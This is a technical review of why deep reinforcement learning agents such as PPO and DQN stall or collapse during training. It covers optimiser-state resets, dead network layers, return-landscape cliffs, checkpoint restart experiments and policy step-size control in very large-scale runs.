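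### Restarting Adam's clock

Ellis and colleagues propose a different way to limit Adam's steps. The learning problem changes with every new batch in PPO, and each time DQN refreshes the older copy of its network. Adam's correction for averages that start at zero depends on t, the number of updates since training began, so it doesn't help when the problem changes later. Their method, Adam-Rel, resets t to zero at each change but keeps the averages, m and v.

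In the extreme case above, the restarted correction multiplies the step by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}/(1-\beta_1^n)$, which cancels the excess and leaves a step of α. If the gradient has not changed, the same factor shrinks the step to 0.32α on the first update and 0.15α on the twelfth. Ellis and colleagues compare this reduction to the common practice of lowering the learning rate over time.

| Atari result | Standard Adam | Clock restarted |
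|---|---|---|
| DQN, ten games, median score relative to humans | 28.8% | 65.7% |
| PPO, 55 games, score at the 75th percentile | 220% | 338% |

Resetting Adam's step count improved PPO's score in 33 of the 55 games. It also helped in Craftax over a billion steps, particularly with the hardest achievements. Equal decay rates did not improve on standard Adam in either PPO test. This result need not contradict the ant results, because Ellis and colleagues were trying to improve performance in runs of standard length, not to prevent a late collapse.

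It is less clear that the gains came from preventing oversized steps. When Ellis and colleagues measured PPO's gradients in Craftax, the overall size rose by only about 29% after each new batch under standard Adam. If a weight's gradient rises by a factor k from a steady value and stays there, the relative step after n updates is

$$\frac{\beta_1^n + k(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}.$$

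For k = 1.29, this peaks at about 1.27, far below 6.6. The jumps may be much larger for individual weights than for the network as a whole, but the average rise is too small to cause very large steps. Adam-Rel's benefit may therefore come largely from taking smaller steps overall. If the gradient stays constant over PPO's typical 16 updates per batch, Adam-Rel's steps average about 18% of their normal size. For DQN, Ellis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a lower constant rate is unlikely to explain the whole gain there.

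Clearing m and v as well as the step count gave worse results. DQN scored 23.5% on the ten Atari games, and PPO did much worse in Atari and Craftax. This conflicts with Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach's earlier report that full resets helped value-based agents. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) suggests that a full reset may be too severe because it discards information that successive batches share.

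A full reset also causes an unusually large first step. On the first update afterwards, $\hat m$ equals the gradient g and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals the size of g, so Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate α. For a weight whose gradient is mostly noise, positive and negative values normally cancel in m and a typical step is only about 0.23α, so the first step after a reset is more than four times the usual size. A PPO agent that resets its optimiser for every batch repeats this large step each time.

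### Testing the optimiser alone

To test whether the optimiser causes a collapse, an experimenter can save the weights and the optimiser state (m, v and t) shortly before return starts to fall, then resume training in three branches with the same random seeds. One branch keeps the optimiser state, another clears it, and the third keeps it but sets both decay rates to 0.99.

If only the branch with the original optimiser state collapses, stale averages probably caused it. If clearing the averages only delays the collapse but retuning the decay rates prevents it, the decay rates are the more likely cause. If all three branches collapse, the cause is probably the weights, the data or another setting such as the learning rate. The experimenter should also repeat the test from a checkpoint saved after the collapse, because even if the optimiser damaged the network, something else may now be preventing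 recovery.

The branches soon collect different data, so exploration can still affect the result. But all three can train on the same stored batch in the first round. Any difference in their weights after that round comes from the optimiser, and the experimenter can score each policy before it gathers new experience.

Nobody has reported this full test on the ant, but Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, ran a similar one on a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. They trained it on 872 episodes of people piloting a simulated lunar lander, and a planner used its predictions to choose actions. In their original run, they stopped training at epoch 300 and resumed it in a new process, which cleared the running averages of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The planner's return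 collapsed after epoch 380, so the restart was an obvious possible cause.

| Seed | Hardware | Optimiser averages at epoch 300 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | RTX 3080 | Cleared | Peaked at 153, then collapsed |
| 12345 | RTX 3080 | Kept | Peaked at 99, then fell to −32 |
| 12345 | RTX 5090 | Kept | Peaked at 168 and ended at 158 |
| 12345 | RTX 5090 | Cleared | Got moderately worse |
| 777 | RTX 3080 | Kept | Stayed healthy |
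| 777 | RTX 3080, then RTX 5090 | Cleared | Stayed healthy |

Clearing Adam's averages on the two healthy runs did not reproduce the collapse, so clearing them is not always enough to cause one. One run collapsed without any restart, so clearing them is not necessary either. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the restart was not the cause. But one of the two healthy runs did get worse after its averages were cleared, so the restart may still have contributed in the original run.

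The study is only weak evidence about the ant. Its world model learned from a fixed dataset, so exploration could not have caused the collapse, whereas PPO replaces its data every round. The model's prediction error also kept falling while the planner's return got worse, so the optimiser was still improving the training objective.

It shows most clearly that experiments need repeated runs. With the same seed, data and settings, a run stayed healthy on one graphics card and collapsed on another, so using the same seeds does not guarantee comparable branches. In a separate set of eight seeds, five runs collapsed. If clearing or retuning the optimiser reduced that rate to two in eight, an experimenter would need about 26 runs per branch for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

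## Policies trapped in bad parameter regions

Retuning Adam reduced the ant's decline but did not stop it, so part of the problem may lie in the weights themselves. *No Representation, No Trust*, by Moalla and colleagues, examines this possibility in PPO's policy network. Clearing Adam's running averages after every batch, or giving both averages the same decay rate, improved performance in some cases but did not prevent collapse. In the collapsed policies, the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, and PPO's updates could not reactivate them.

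### From growing pre-activations to collapse

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots, including the ant, for 5 million. They tested each robot with both tanh and ReLU units, and ran five seeds per setting. The policy and the critic were separate networks. To make the decline start sooner, they raised the number of epochs, the passes PPO makes over each batch.

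The first sign of trouble was a rise in the norm of the last hidden layer's pre-activations, the values its units receive before applying their activation function. This happened in every task. Feature rank, which counts the independent directions in that layer's outputs, eventually fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups. Return collapsed in three games and on three robots. With more epochs, the pre-activations grew faster and rank fell earlier. Fewer epochs delayed the collapse but did not prevent it if training went on long enough.

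In the game Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the critic was probably not the cause. In most tasks the critic's rank fell only after return had fallen and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, however, where rewards are sparse from the start, the critic's rank collapsed first.

The number of epochs is an optimiser setting, so its effect suggests that the trouble began with the updates, although runs with different numbers of epochs soon collect different data. Moalla and colleagues also tested how well the policy network could fit targets with a newly initialised optimiser. The network became much worse at this around the collapse, which neither poor exploration nor stale running averages can explain. The test had a fixed training budget, however, so it can't distinguish a network that is stuck from one that learns very slowly.

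### When every unit in a layer is off

For a completely inactive ReLU layer, we can work out which weights are stuck. Let φ(s) be the outputs of the last hidden layer in state s. The policy is

$$\pi(\cdot|s) = \text{softmax}(W\phi(s) + b),$$

where W holds the output weights and b the biases. If every unit is off in every state, φ(s) is zero and the policy is softmax(b), with the same action probabilities everywhere. The gradient for W is proportional to φ(s), so it is zero. The earlier layers receive no gradient either, because a ReLU that is off passes none back. Only b can still learn.

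Suppose the agent must go left in half of all states and right in the other half. If it can adjust only a bias b, it chooses correctly half the time, whatever probability it gives to left. Changing b therefore doesn't affect the expected reward, and an entropy bonus pushes the policy towards equal probabilities. The network could escape if the agent met a state that switched a unit back on, but an agent that acts the same way everywhere probably won't get far enough to see many new states.

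Saturated tanh units have a similar effect, because their nearly constant outputs make the whole layer act like an extra bias.

A policy with the same action probabilities in every state can still have high entropy, which looks like healthy exploration on a plot. Moalla and colleagues found exactly this combination. An experimenter can detect it by comparing the policy's average entropy within a state with the entropy of its action probabilities averaged over all states. The two are equal when the probabilities don't vary between states. Suppose a healthy policy goes left with probability 0.9 in half the states and right with probability 0.9 in the rest. Its average entropy within a state is 0.33, while the entropy of its averaged probabilities is 0.69. For a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every state, both figures are 0.69.

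PPO's probability ratios can be misleading in the same way. After the collapse, they stay within the clipping range only because the policy has almost stopped changing.

### Why clipping does not prevent the collapse

Clipping can fail because an update for one state also changes the policy in others. This effect is small when different states use different features, but as units die, the features of different states become more alike, and so do their gradients.

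Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only one active unit left. Suppose the unit's output is 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the same action is good in both. The policy initially gives that action a probability of 0.5 in each state, so with a clipping range of 0.2 the limit is 0.6. State y reaches 0.6 first, when x is only at 0.53. The updates for x continue until x also reaches 0.6, which pushes y to 0.77. That is 1.54 times its starting probability, although clipping was meant to keep this ratio to at most 1.2. If the unit's output had opposite signs in the two states, raising the action's probability in one would lower it in the other.

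In the Atari runs, ratios already below the clipping range fell much further around the collapse. While the features were still rich, their quality had no clear relationship with how far the ratios were outside the range. Moalla and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. The failure of clipping may speed up the last stage of the decline, but it doesn't explain why the features began to deteriorate.

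Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty on changes in the pre-activations u during each round of updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \|u_\theta(s_t) - u_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|^2\right].$$

The penalty applies to pre-activations because gradients can't pass back through a dead unit's output. With PFO, the policy networks had fewer dead units, higher feature rank and fewer extreme probability ratios. Return no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame. These results support the idea that deteriorating features contribute to collapse. But limiting how much the features change also limits how much the policy can change in each round, which could account for some of the benefit. PFO was also active from the start, so the runs show how to keep a policy from getting trapped but don't test whether PFO can free one that already is.

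Letting the policy and critic share their hidden layers reduced the collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame, but in Gravitar the shared features collapsed. When Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. Sparse rewards can therefore damage a policy's features through the critic when the two share layers.

PPO can collapse without showing the signs of a dead layer. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on three increasingly difficult levels of Starpilot. PPO could learn each level separately, but return collapsed when training moved from one level to the next. Neither a wider clipping range nor regularly shrinking the weights and adding random noise prevented this. Before the collapse, gradients were still large and the policy was changing rapidly. The researchers attribute the failure to badly directed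 updates, and penalising the distance between successive policies helped. Recording gradient size can therefore help distinguish this failure from a fully inactive layer, which should bring the gradients for most weights to zero.

### A softmax that is almost certain

A policy can also get stuck at very low entropy. With two actions, the derivative of an action's probability p with respect to its logit (the input to the softmax) is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, roughly 250 times smaller. If the other action is better, the average gradient towards it shrinks by the same factor.

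The average gradient is small because the agent takes the rare action only once in 1,000 visits, but a single sample of that action still gives a large gradient. More exploration can therefore help directly. PPO's clipping slows the recovery further. If each batch raises the rare action's probability by 20%, it takes about 34 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.5, even if every batch contains the action. A policy therefore recovers very slowly from a saturated softmax, and it may never recover from a dead ReLU layer.

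Low entropy can trap a policy even when the gradient is exact. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed and colleagues used a 5 × 5 gridworld with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They calculated the gradient from the rules of the environment, so missing experience and sampling noise could not affect learning. About 25% of random starting weights still led to a suboptimal policy. The nearly deterministic policies for the two rewards lay in flat regions, with a sharp valley of poor policies between them.

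Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing it brought the share of suboptimal results down to zero. The bonus changed the shape of the objective so that many directions led uphill from the poor solution. It can't have helped by producing better data, because the agent collected no data. So an agent that recovers after an increase in entropy did not necessarily have an exploration problem.

Whether action noise helps a policy escape a bad parameter region depends on the task. On the simulated robot Hopper, Ahmed and colleagues found a poor policy that looked like a local optimum when its actions had no noise. With a noise level of σ = 1, most of the downward curvature around it disappeared, and return rose steadily along a straight line in parameter space to a better policy. They found no such path on HalfCheetah, where entropy also made little difference to the final return. These policies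 had only hundreds of parameters, so the results may differ for deep networks.

### An auction agent that stopped winning

In an auction, a policy can lose its learning signal by bidding too little. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in five consecutive auctions against a competitor who always bid 5. The winner pays its own bid immediately, and at the end of the episode the agent receives the value of everything it has won. The highest possible return is 25, and an agent that loses every auction gets 0. The agents initially bid around 10, so they won from the beginning.

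An actor-critic agent trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ improved in all three runs, then fell to near-zero return and stayed there until training ended after 500 rounds. It collapsed much earlier at 10⁻⁷, while at 10⁻⁹ it learned slowly and did not collapse before training ended.

The lack of recovery is easiest to understand in REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that Kumar and colleagues also tested. REINFORCE weights the gradient for each action by the return that followed, so if every return in a batch is zero, the update is zero. Suppose the average bid has fallen to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A winning bid must then be at least four standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 0.00003. With 250 bids per round, the agent would win about once in 126 rounds. A critic can still produce non-zero updates between wins, but they won't necessarily move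 the policy back towards winning bids.

The network produced its bids through a ReLU, which may have added to the problem by becoming inactive. Kumar and colleagues replaced it with softplus, whose slope never reaches zero. At a learning rate where the ReLU version of the actor-critic collapsed, all three softplus runs kept a high return. But softplus also makes the updates effectively smaller, which might explain the improvement. At a learning rate ten times higher, all three softplus runs collapsed too, so an inactive ReLU can't be the only cause.

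A check on the critic suggests how one collapse began. Kumar and colleagues examined a copy of the agent from near the start of the collapse, in a state with two auctions left. Winning the first auction for just over 5 points led to about 20 points of later reward, a net gain of about 15, while losing it led to about 10. The critic estimated the later reward as almost zero in both cases, so it valued a win at −5 and a loss at 0, which taught the actor to bid less. This check covers one state in a single rerun, but it explains why some actor-critic runs still collapsed when the size of each update was limited. The same limit kept REINFORCE's return high at every setting tried.

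In this run, it seems that a bad learning signal started the damage and the lack of winning bids then prevented recovery. Temporarily widening the range of bids would test whether the lack of wins was the obstacle. If the agent started winning and recovered, missing rewards had been preventing recovery. If it won some auctions but its average bid still didn't change, an inactive output would be a more likely cause.

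### A trap that fresh weights do not fix

An agent can also get stuck when poor features lead it to collect data that reinforces those features. Shi, Han and colleagues prove this for a small task in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The network must represent three features in two dimensions, so some must overlap. The agent chooses between two branches, S and E. Features 1 and 2 never occur together on S, so the best representation for S puts them in the same direction. On E they sometimes occur together, and a network with that representation can't tell them apart.

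In the example, S then earns 0 and E earns −0.5, so an agent that tries E correctly finds that E is currently worse and returns to S. E would earn 0.5 if the network adapted to data from E, but the best representation doesn't start to change until the agent chooses E more than about 38% of the time.

Shi and colleagues show that the agent can escape if its training gives enough weight to stored data from the better branch, whichever branch the agent currently prefers. Occasional random actions would not be enough, and replacing the network's parameters would not help, because a fresh network trained on the same data would arrive at the same overlap.

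In another experiment, PPO agents with networks of the same size initially favoured different actions. They developed different patterns of interference, ranked the actions in opposite orders and ended with different policies. Giving them access to neglected states improved return even when the layers that produce the features were frozen, so better features can't account for all of the gain.

### When one update ruins a good policy

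Return can drop sharply after a small change in the weights, and another small change may restore it, so a sudden fall does not mean that the policy is trapped. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, call such a drop a cliff. They saved policies during PPO training and moved each one a short distance along an accurately estimated gradient. They counted a drop as a cliff if return fell by at least half within that distance and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that task.

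To test whether cliffs affect training, researchers took 12 checkpoints near cliffs and 12 others, and trained each for 2,048 steps in ten trials. They compared PPO with A2C, a similar method without clipping. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and with all 2,048 steps in one batch, A2C's return fell by an average of 7.0% near cliffs and rose by 4.4% elsewhere. PPO's return fell by 0.2% near cliffs and 0.1% elsewhere.

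Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO copes better with cliffs than A2C does. But PPO also failed to improve at checkpoints without cliffs, so its parameters may have changed too little to reach one. Even A2C's average drop in reward never exceeded 8.5% at any setting, far less than the 50% drop that defined a cliff. The experiment confirms that cliffs can harm training, but it doesn't show that they cause long declines.

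A cliff in a plot of return may also be noise. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues mapped return around a policy for a simulated humanoid. The surface looked jagged with 2,000 steps of experience per estimate, but fairly smooth with 100,000. Sullivan and colleagues used at least 200,000 steps per point, which was enough for most tasks, but in Montezuma's Revenge the standard error still averaged 65% of the mean return.

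Ilyas and colleagues also found that PPO's training objective predicted return less well as training went on. Late in training, moving the policy's parameters in the direction of PPO's update often lowered the true return, even when they measured it over a million steps.

### How often single updates cause failures

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues measured the risk that a single update sharply lowers a policy's return. They collected 600 policies from PPO, SAC and TD3, made 1,000 different one-step updates to each, and ran the updated policies without action noise from the same starting state. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in this risk.

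The failed robots usually moved almost exactly like the successful ones until they made a sudden misstep. The misstep ended the episode for the two-legged walker, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Most updates from the same checkpoint still produced a good policy, so these failures alone don't indicate that the policy was trapped.

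Rahn and colleagues used this measure to make TD3 policies more stable. After each proposed update, they estimated how badly the new policy might perform after one further update. If the worst outcomes were clearly worse than before, they restored the previous networks and replay buffer. Within 40 gradient steps, this reduced the risk of large drops more than ordinary TD3 training did. The method needs many extra test episodes for every update, which take a long time to run outside a fast simulator.

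Another way to measure this fragility is to change the weights randomly and see how large the changes must be before the policy fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) does this with 64 altered copies of each checkpoint. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve weights by testing random changes, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how failure was defined. The comparison left out checkpoints that had not solved the task, including 27% of PPO's.

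Some tasks may have more than isolated cliffs. Wang et al. (2023) argue in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that return can vary so irregularly with the weights that gradient methods fail, and they propose a way to use samples to detect where this happens.

### Interpolating between checkpoints

Mixing the weights of two checkpoints can show whether a region of poor policies separates them. For checkpoints with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the experimenter scores policies with weights

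$$\theta = \alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$$

for values of α between 0 and 1. Rahn and colleagues tested 100 intermediate policies for each of 500 pairs per task. When the two checkpoints came from the same run, return almost never collapsed between them. In the examples they plotted, this held even for checkpoints at least 100,000 updates apart. Between different runs, the path often crossed large regions of low return.

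This suggests that a run usually stays within one connected region of reasonably good policies. The plotted pairs had similar returns, so they don't show whether a collapsed policy is still connected to that region. An experimenter could test this by interpolating between checkpoints from before and after the collapse. If return recovers after a tiny move back towards the earlier weights, the policy has probably crossed a cliff in the return landscape.

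With a dead layer, return should stay low for much longer. Suppose a unit's input was 2 before the collapse and is −6 afterwards, and the earlier layers have not changed. The unit stays off until the weights have moved three-quarters of the way back to their old values. Small random changes to the collapsed network would therefore probably fail to recover the better policy.

If return rises steadily along a straight line from the policy's current parameters, a route out exists, although the agent's own gradient may not follow it. If return falls along that line, a curved path might still avoid the region of low return, as Ahmed and colleagues point out.

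### Restarting from before and after the fall

Restarting training from saved checkpoints directly tests whether a policy can recover. The experimenter takes one checkpoint from just before the fall in performance and one from just after it, and makes several copies of each, including the optimiser state. Each copy then trains with the original settings but a different random seed.

| Copies from before the fall | Copies from after the fall | Likely explanation |
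|---|---|---|
| Most keep their return | Most recover | An unlucky update sent the policy over a cliff |
| Most keep their return | Few recover | An unlucky update led into a trap |
| Most fall again | Most recover | The settings cause repeated but temporary falls |
| Most fall again | Few recover | The cause was already present, and the policy then became trapped |

Sullivan and colleagues came close to this design, but their trials were too short to show whether a damaged policy would recover.

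The number of copies limits what the test can establish. If none of ten copies recovers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how long the copies train, because a policy with a saturated softmax may need far more time to recover than one that has just gone over a cliff.

If the later copies don't recover, the experimenter needs to find out whether the weights or the data are preventing recovery. One way is to record states visited by the earlier, successful policy and train a later copy to reproduce that policy's action probabilities in those states. This is supervised learning on good data, so the copy doesn't depend on its own exploration. If the copy can't learn the old behaviour but a fresh network can, the copy's weights are probably trapped. If it learns the behaviour and keeps it when normal training resumes, poor data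 were probably preventing recovery. If it learns the behaviour and then loses it, the next thing to change is a training setting, such as the policy step size.

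## PPO runs of billions of steps: policy updates too large for the data

PPO can stop improving because it changes its policy too much after each batch of data. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman and colleagues argue that this causes some plateaus even though the network can still learn, its weights are not trapped and its data are adequate.

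### Two loops, each with its own step size

PPO has an outer loop, which collects a batch and updates the policy, and an inner loop, which takes the gradient steps within each update. In the default set-up for simulated robots, 2,048 copies of the environment run in parallel for 256 steps each, which gives a batch of 524,288 steps. The inner loop goes through the batch eight times, splitting it into 32 minibatches each time, for a total of 256 gradient steps.

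Beukman and colleagues distinguish the two loops as follows.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The weights, at every gradient step | The policy, from one batch to the next |
| What sets the step size | Adam's learning rate | The pull towards an earlier policy, and the number of passes over the batch |
| Where the noise comes from | A minibatch differs from the full batch | The full batch differs from the true objective |

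The inner loop can optimise its objective well and still produce a worse policy. If a poor action happens to precede several lucky outcomes in one batch, a precise optimiser will make that action more likely. The further the policy moves based on a single batch, the more errors of this kind it picks up. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that PPO's updates often lowered the true return late in training.

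### How a policy can keep moving without improving

Beukman and colleagues treat the outer loop as gradient descent with noisy gradients. The simplest case is to minimise x², whose gradient is 2x, when each measured gradient contains random noise ξ with mean zero and variance s. At rate h, each update is

$$x \leftarrow x - h(2x + \xi) = (1-2h)x - h\xi.$$

In the long run, the variance V of x must be the same before and after an update, so $V = (1-2h)^2V + h^2s$. Solving for V gives

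$$V = \frac{hs}{4(1-h)}.$$

With s = 1, a rate of 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.028, which is a typical distance of 0.17 from the minimum. A rate of 0.01 leaves a variance of 0.0025, a typical distance of 0.05. At the higher rate, x still moves by about 0.1 per update, but these moves no longer bring it closer to the minimum on average.

The lower rate takes longer to bring x close to zero. If x starts at 10, the average of x² after ten updates is about 1.2 at the higher rate and 67 at the lower one. After 500 updates, the average is 11 times smaller at the lower rate. The best rate therefore depends on how long training will last. The other remedy is to use more data per update. Averaging ten gradient measurements reduces s to 0.1, so even the higher rate leaves a variance of only 0.0028.

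PPO behaved similarly on a task where one policy had to steer 512 different simulated robot bodies to a target. Agents with a large policy step size stopped improving early, and those with a very small one were still learning slowly after a billion steps. In the stalled agents, the gradients and policy changes stayed large, unlike in a policy whose last layer has died.

### Controlling the policy step size with PPO-EWMA

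Testing this idea requires changing how fast the policy moves without changing how much data it collects. This is difficult in ordinary PPO because the old policy serves two purposes. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) distinguishes between using it to correct for data collected by an earlier policy and using it as a reference that the new policy must stay close to. Only the correction requires the policy that collected the batch.

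Their variant, PPO-EWMA, uses a separate reference policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the behaviour policy and every π is the probability of the action taken. The reference's weights are an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of the current weights. After each gradient step,

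$$\theta_{\text{prox}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{prox}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta.$$

The average age of the weights in this mixture, in gradient steps, is $1/(1-\beta)-1$, known as its centre of mass. With β = 0.9 it is 9, and with β = 256/257 it is 256. An older reference restricts policy changes more. In ordinary PPO with 256 gradient steps per round, the reference is about 128 steps old on average.

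Hilton and colleagues checked that the two purposes are separate by delaying PPO's use of its data. On 16 ProcGen games, even a short delay hurt ordinary PPO's performance. With the separate reference, performance hardly fell until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 environment steps. PPO can therefore learn from fairly old data if it corrects for their age and limits how fast the policy changes.

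### Changing the pull on a stalled checkpoint

Beukman and colleagues trained agents on the 512 robot bodies with a centre of mass of either 16 or 256. The agents trained with 16, the weaker pull, levelled off at a lower success rate. The researchers then loaded checkpoints from both groups and swapped the settings.

Strengthening the pull on the stalled agents restarted learning immediately, and they eventually did as well as the agents that had used 256 throughout. Weakening the pull on the better agents reduced their performance to the lower plateau. Reloading a checkpoint cannot explain both results, since one group improved and the other got worse.

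This is strong evidence against a parameter trap or lost plasticity in these agents. Either would be a property of the stalled weights, which the new run inherited. If those weights had been badly damaged, the new run should have stayed below agents with a healthy history. The reverse swap shows that good weights did not protect an agent either, so the level each agent reached depended on its current setting rather than its past.

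Inadequate data are also an unlikely cause. At the moment of the swap, the same policy was still collecting the same amount of experience from the same robots, and this was enough for learning to resume. The data must have improved later as the policy did, but that can't explain why the agent began to improve.

In the reverse swap, larger policy steps were enough to undo part of what the agent had learned, even though the task had not changed and the agent already had a good policy.

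### Why a lower learning rate was not enough

A lower learning rate should also make the policy move less, but at a centre of mass of 8, no learning rate that Beukman and colleagues tested came close to the performance of a well-chosen centre of mass. They tested five rates, from 0.00001 to 0.003, at centres of mass of 8, 256 and 4,096. They tried each rate both constant and falling gradually to zero, and kept the better result. Roughly the same learning rate was best at all three centres of mass.

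With a weak pull, many small gradient steps can still add up to a large change in the policy. A lower learning rate reduces that change, but it also slows everything else the network has to learn, including the critic's estimates. In these runs of a billion steps, tuning the learning rate could not replace tuning the pull, although the lowest rates might have done better with more time.

The other settings behaved as the model predicts. A wide clipping range caused early plateaus, and a narrow one slowed learning. More passes over each batch also made plateaus more likely when the pull was weak. Clipping is a rather imprecise control because a large Adam step can overshoot the limit before clipping takes effect. Even with a clipping range of zero, agents learned something and benefited from many passes over the data.

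Larger batches made a weak pull less harmful. Every agent had the same number of policy updates, so agents with larger batches also trained on more data. The result supports the claim that noise matters, but doesn't show that large batches make better use of a fixed amount of experience.

### The data-to-divergence ratio

Beukman and colleagues combine the amount of data and the size of the policy change in one number, the data-to-divergence ratio:

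$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\text{number of data points}}{\text{KL divergence from the behaviour policy}}.$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If a policy collects 500,000 steps and then changes by a KL divergence of 10, its ratio of steps to divergence is 50,000. Collecting twice as much data or halving the divergence would raise the ratio to 100,000.

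On the robot task, agents with a low ratio stalled early and gained little from longer training, while those with a high ratio learned too slowly to finish within the training budget. The best ratio rose as the budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion steps, just as the best rate in the x² example falls when training lasts longer. The ratio that performs best in a short run can therefore stall in a long one.

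The ratio is less well tested than the idea behind it. The published comparison varied only the centre of mass and the random seed, so it doesn't show that doubling the data has the same effect as halving the movement. The ratio is also an average over the whole run, so it is easier to use for diagnosis than for choosing settings in advance.

### More environments and smaller minibatches

Running more environments in parallel raises the ratio in two ways. It gives each update more data, and it makes the reference policy older in environment steps, because the policy collects more steps before each change. Hilton and colleagues had already identified the second effect.

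The experimenter must then decide how to divide the larger batch. Beukman and colleagues compared three options using 64 to 16,384 environments: more minibatches of the same size, larger minibatches, or larger minibatches with a higher learning rate. Keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed worked most reliably, because each gradient step stays much the same and only the number of steps grows.

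Beukman and colleagues applied this to five difficult tasks with simulated robot hands and arms. An earlier study had used 24,576 environments with minibatches of 98,304 steps. They changed only the minibatch size, returning it to the simulator's usual 16,384. PPO did much better, and so did SAPG, which the earlier study had proposed as an improvement on PPO. The gap between the two methods also shrank.

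This is good evidence for the recipe, but it doesn't test the explanation of plateaus. Data per round stayed the same, while gradient steps per round on the three robot-arm tasks rose from 8 to 48, which would normally move the policy further. The original settings probably made too little use of each batch, which is an inner-loop problem.

### Kinetix: from five billion steps to a trillion

The longest runs used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator that generates a very wide variety of small control tasks, called levels. The training program favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. Beukman and colleagues trained separately on small, medium and large levels, and measured the share of a fixed random set of levels that the agent solved.

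With the default 2,048 environments, PPO stalled at about five billion steps and then began to decline. With 1,048,576 environments, spread over 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher success rate. Adding environments helped most on the large levels, while 65,536 seemed to be enough on the small ones. Each condition had three seeds.

The default agent stalled after about 9,500 rounds of data collection and policy updates. At 268 million steps per round, the larger run completed only about 3,700 rounds in its trillion steps, so it may yet stall. But it had made about 30 million gradient steps, compared with 2.4 million for the default agent, so the number of gradient steps alone cannot explain why the default agent stalled.

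Some further runs kept the number of environments at 8,192 and changed other settings.

| Change at 8,192 environments | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning rate five times lower | Avoided the early plateau, but was too slow to be practical |
| Stronger pull towards earlier policies | Higher success rate and a later plateau |
| A search through more levels and a larger store of useful ones | Did not prevent the plateau |

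The second row is the most useful because only the pull changed while the number of environments stayed fixed. It suggests that a smaller policy step size accounts for part of the benefit of a million environments. The million-environment run had also searched through more levels to find suitable ones, but the last row shows that this search alone was not enough.

The rest of the benefit could come from less noise or from more varied data. In Kinetix nearly every environment runs a different level, so a larger batch also covers more kinds of task. The mix of data can matter even when the quantity stays the same. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that restarting all environments at the same moment destabilised PPO when each round covered only a short part of an episode. Starting them at different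 points gave more even coverage. An experiment could separate variety from quantity in Kinetix by running a million environments on only as many different levels per round as the 8,192-environment agent sees.

The x² model also doesn't explain the default agent's decline. With a fixed rate and fixed noise, x stays at the same average distance from the minimum. For performance to fall, the policy steps or the noise must grow, or something else must go wrong. If s rose from 1 to 4 at a rate of 0.1, the variance of x would rise from 0.028 to 0.11. But the Kinetix results measure success and speed, not noise or policy movement, so they can't show whether either grew.

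Beukman and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with dense rewards, where a small change in behaviour usually produces a small change in return. In a game with sparse rewards like Montezuma's Revenge, averaging over more episodes without reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. The team also never swapped settings on a stalled Kinetix checkpoint, so the evidence that damaged weights did not cause the stall is weaker for Kinetix than for the robot task.

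### Is the network also deteriorating?

In November 2026, a second group reported signs of damage in Kinetix agents. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a different rule for choosing levels. Over two billion steps, the weights grew and the agents performed worse on more complex levels. On the large levels, feature rank fell sharply and the critic became much worse at ranking situations by the return that followed.

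They then limited the size of the critic's weights after every update and trained the critic to assign probabilities to ranges of values instead of predicting one number, which limits the gradient from a large error. On the small levels, ordinary PPO's return fell between two and five billion steps while its weights kept growing. With both changes, return continued to rise. Both versions used the same number of environments and the same rule for choosing levels.

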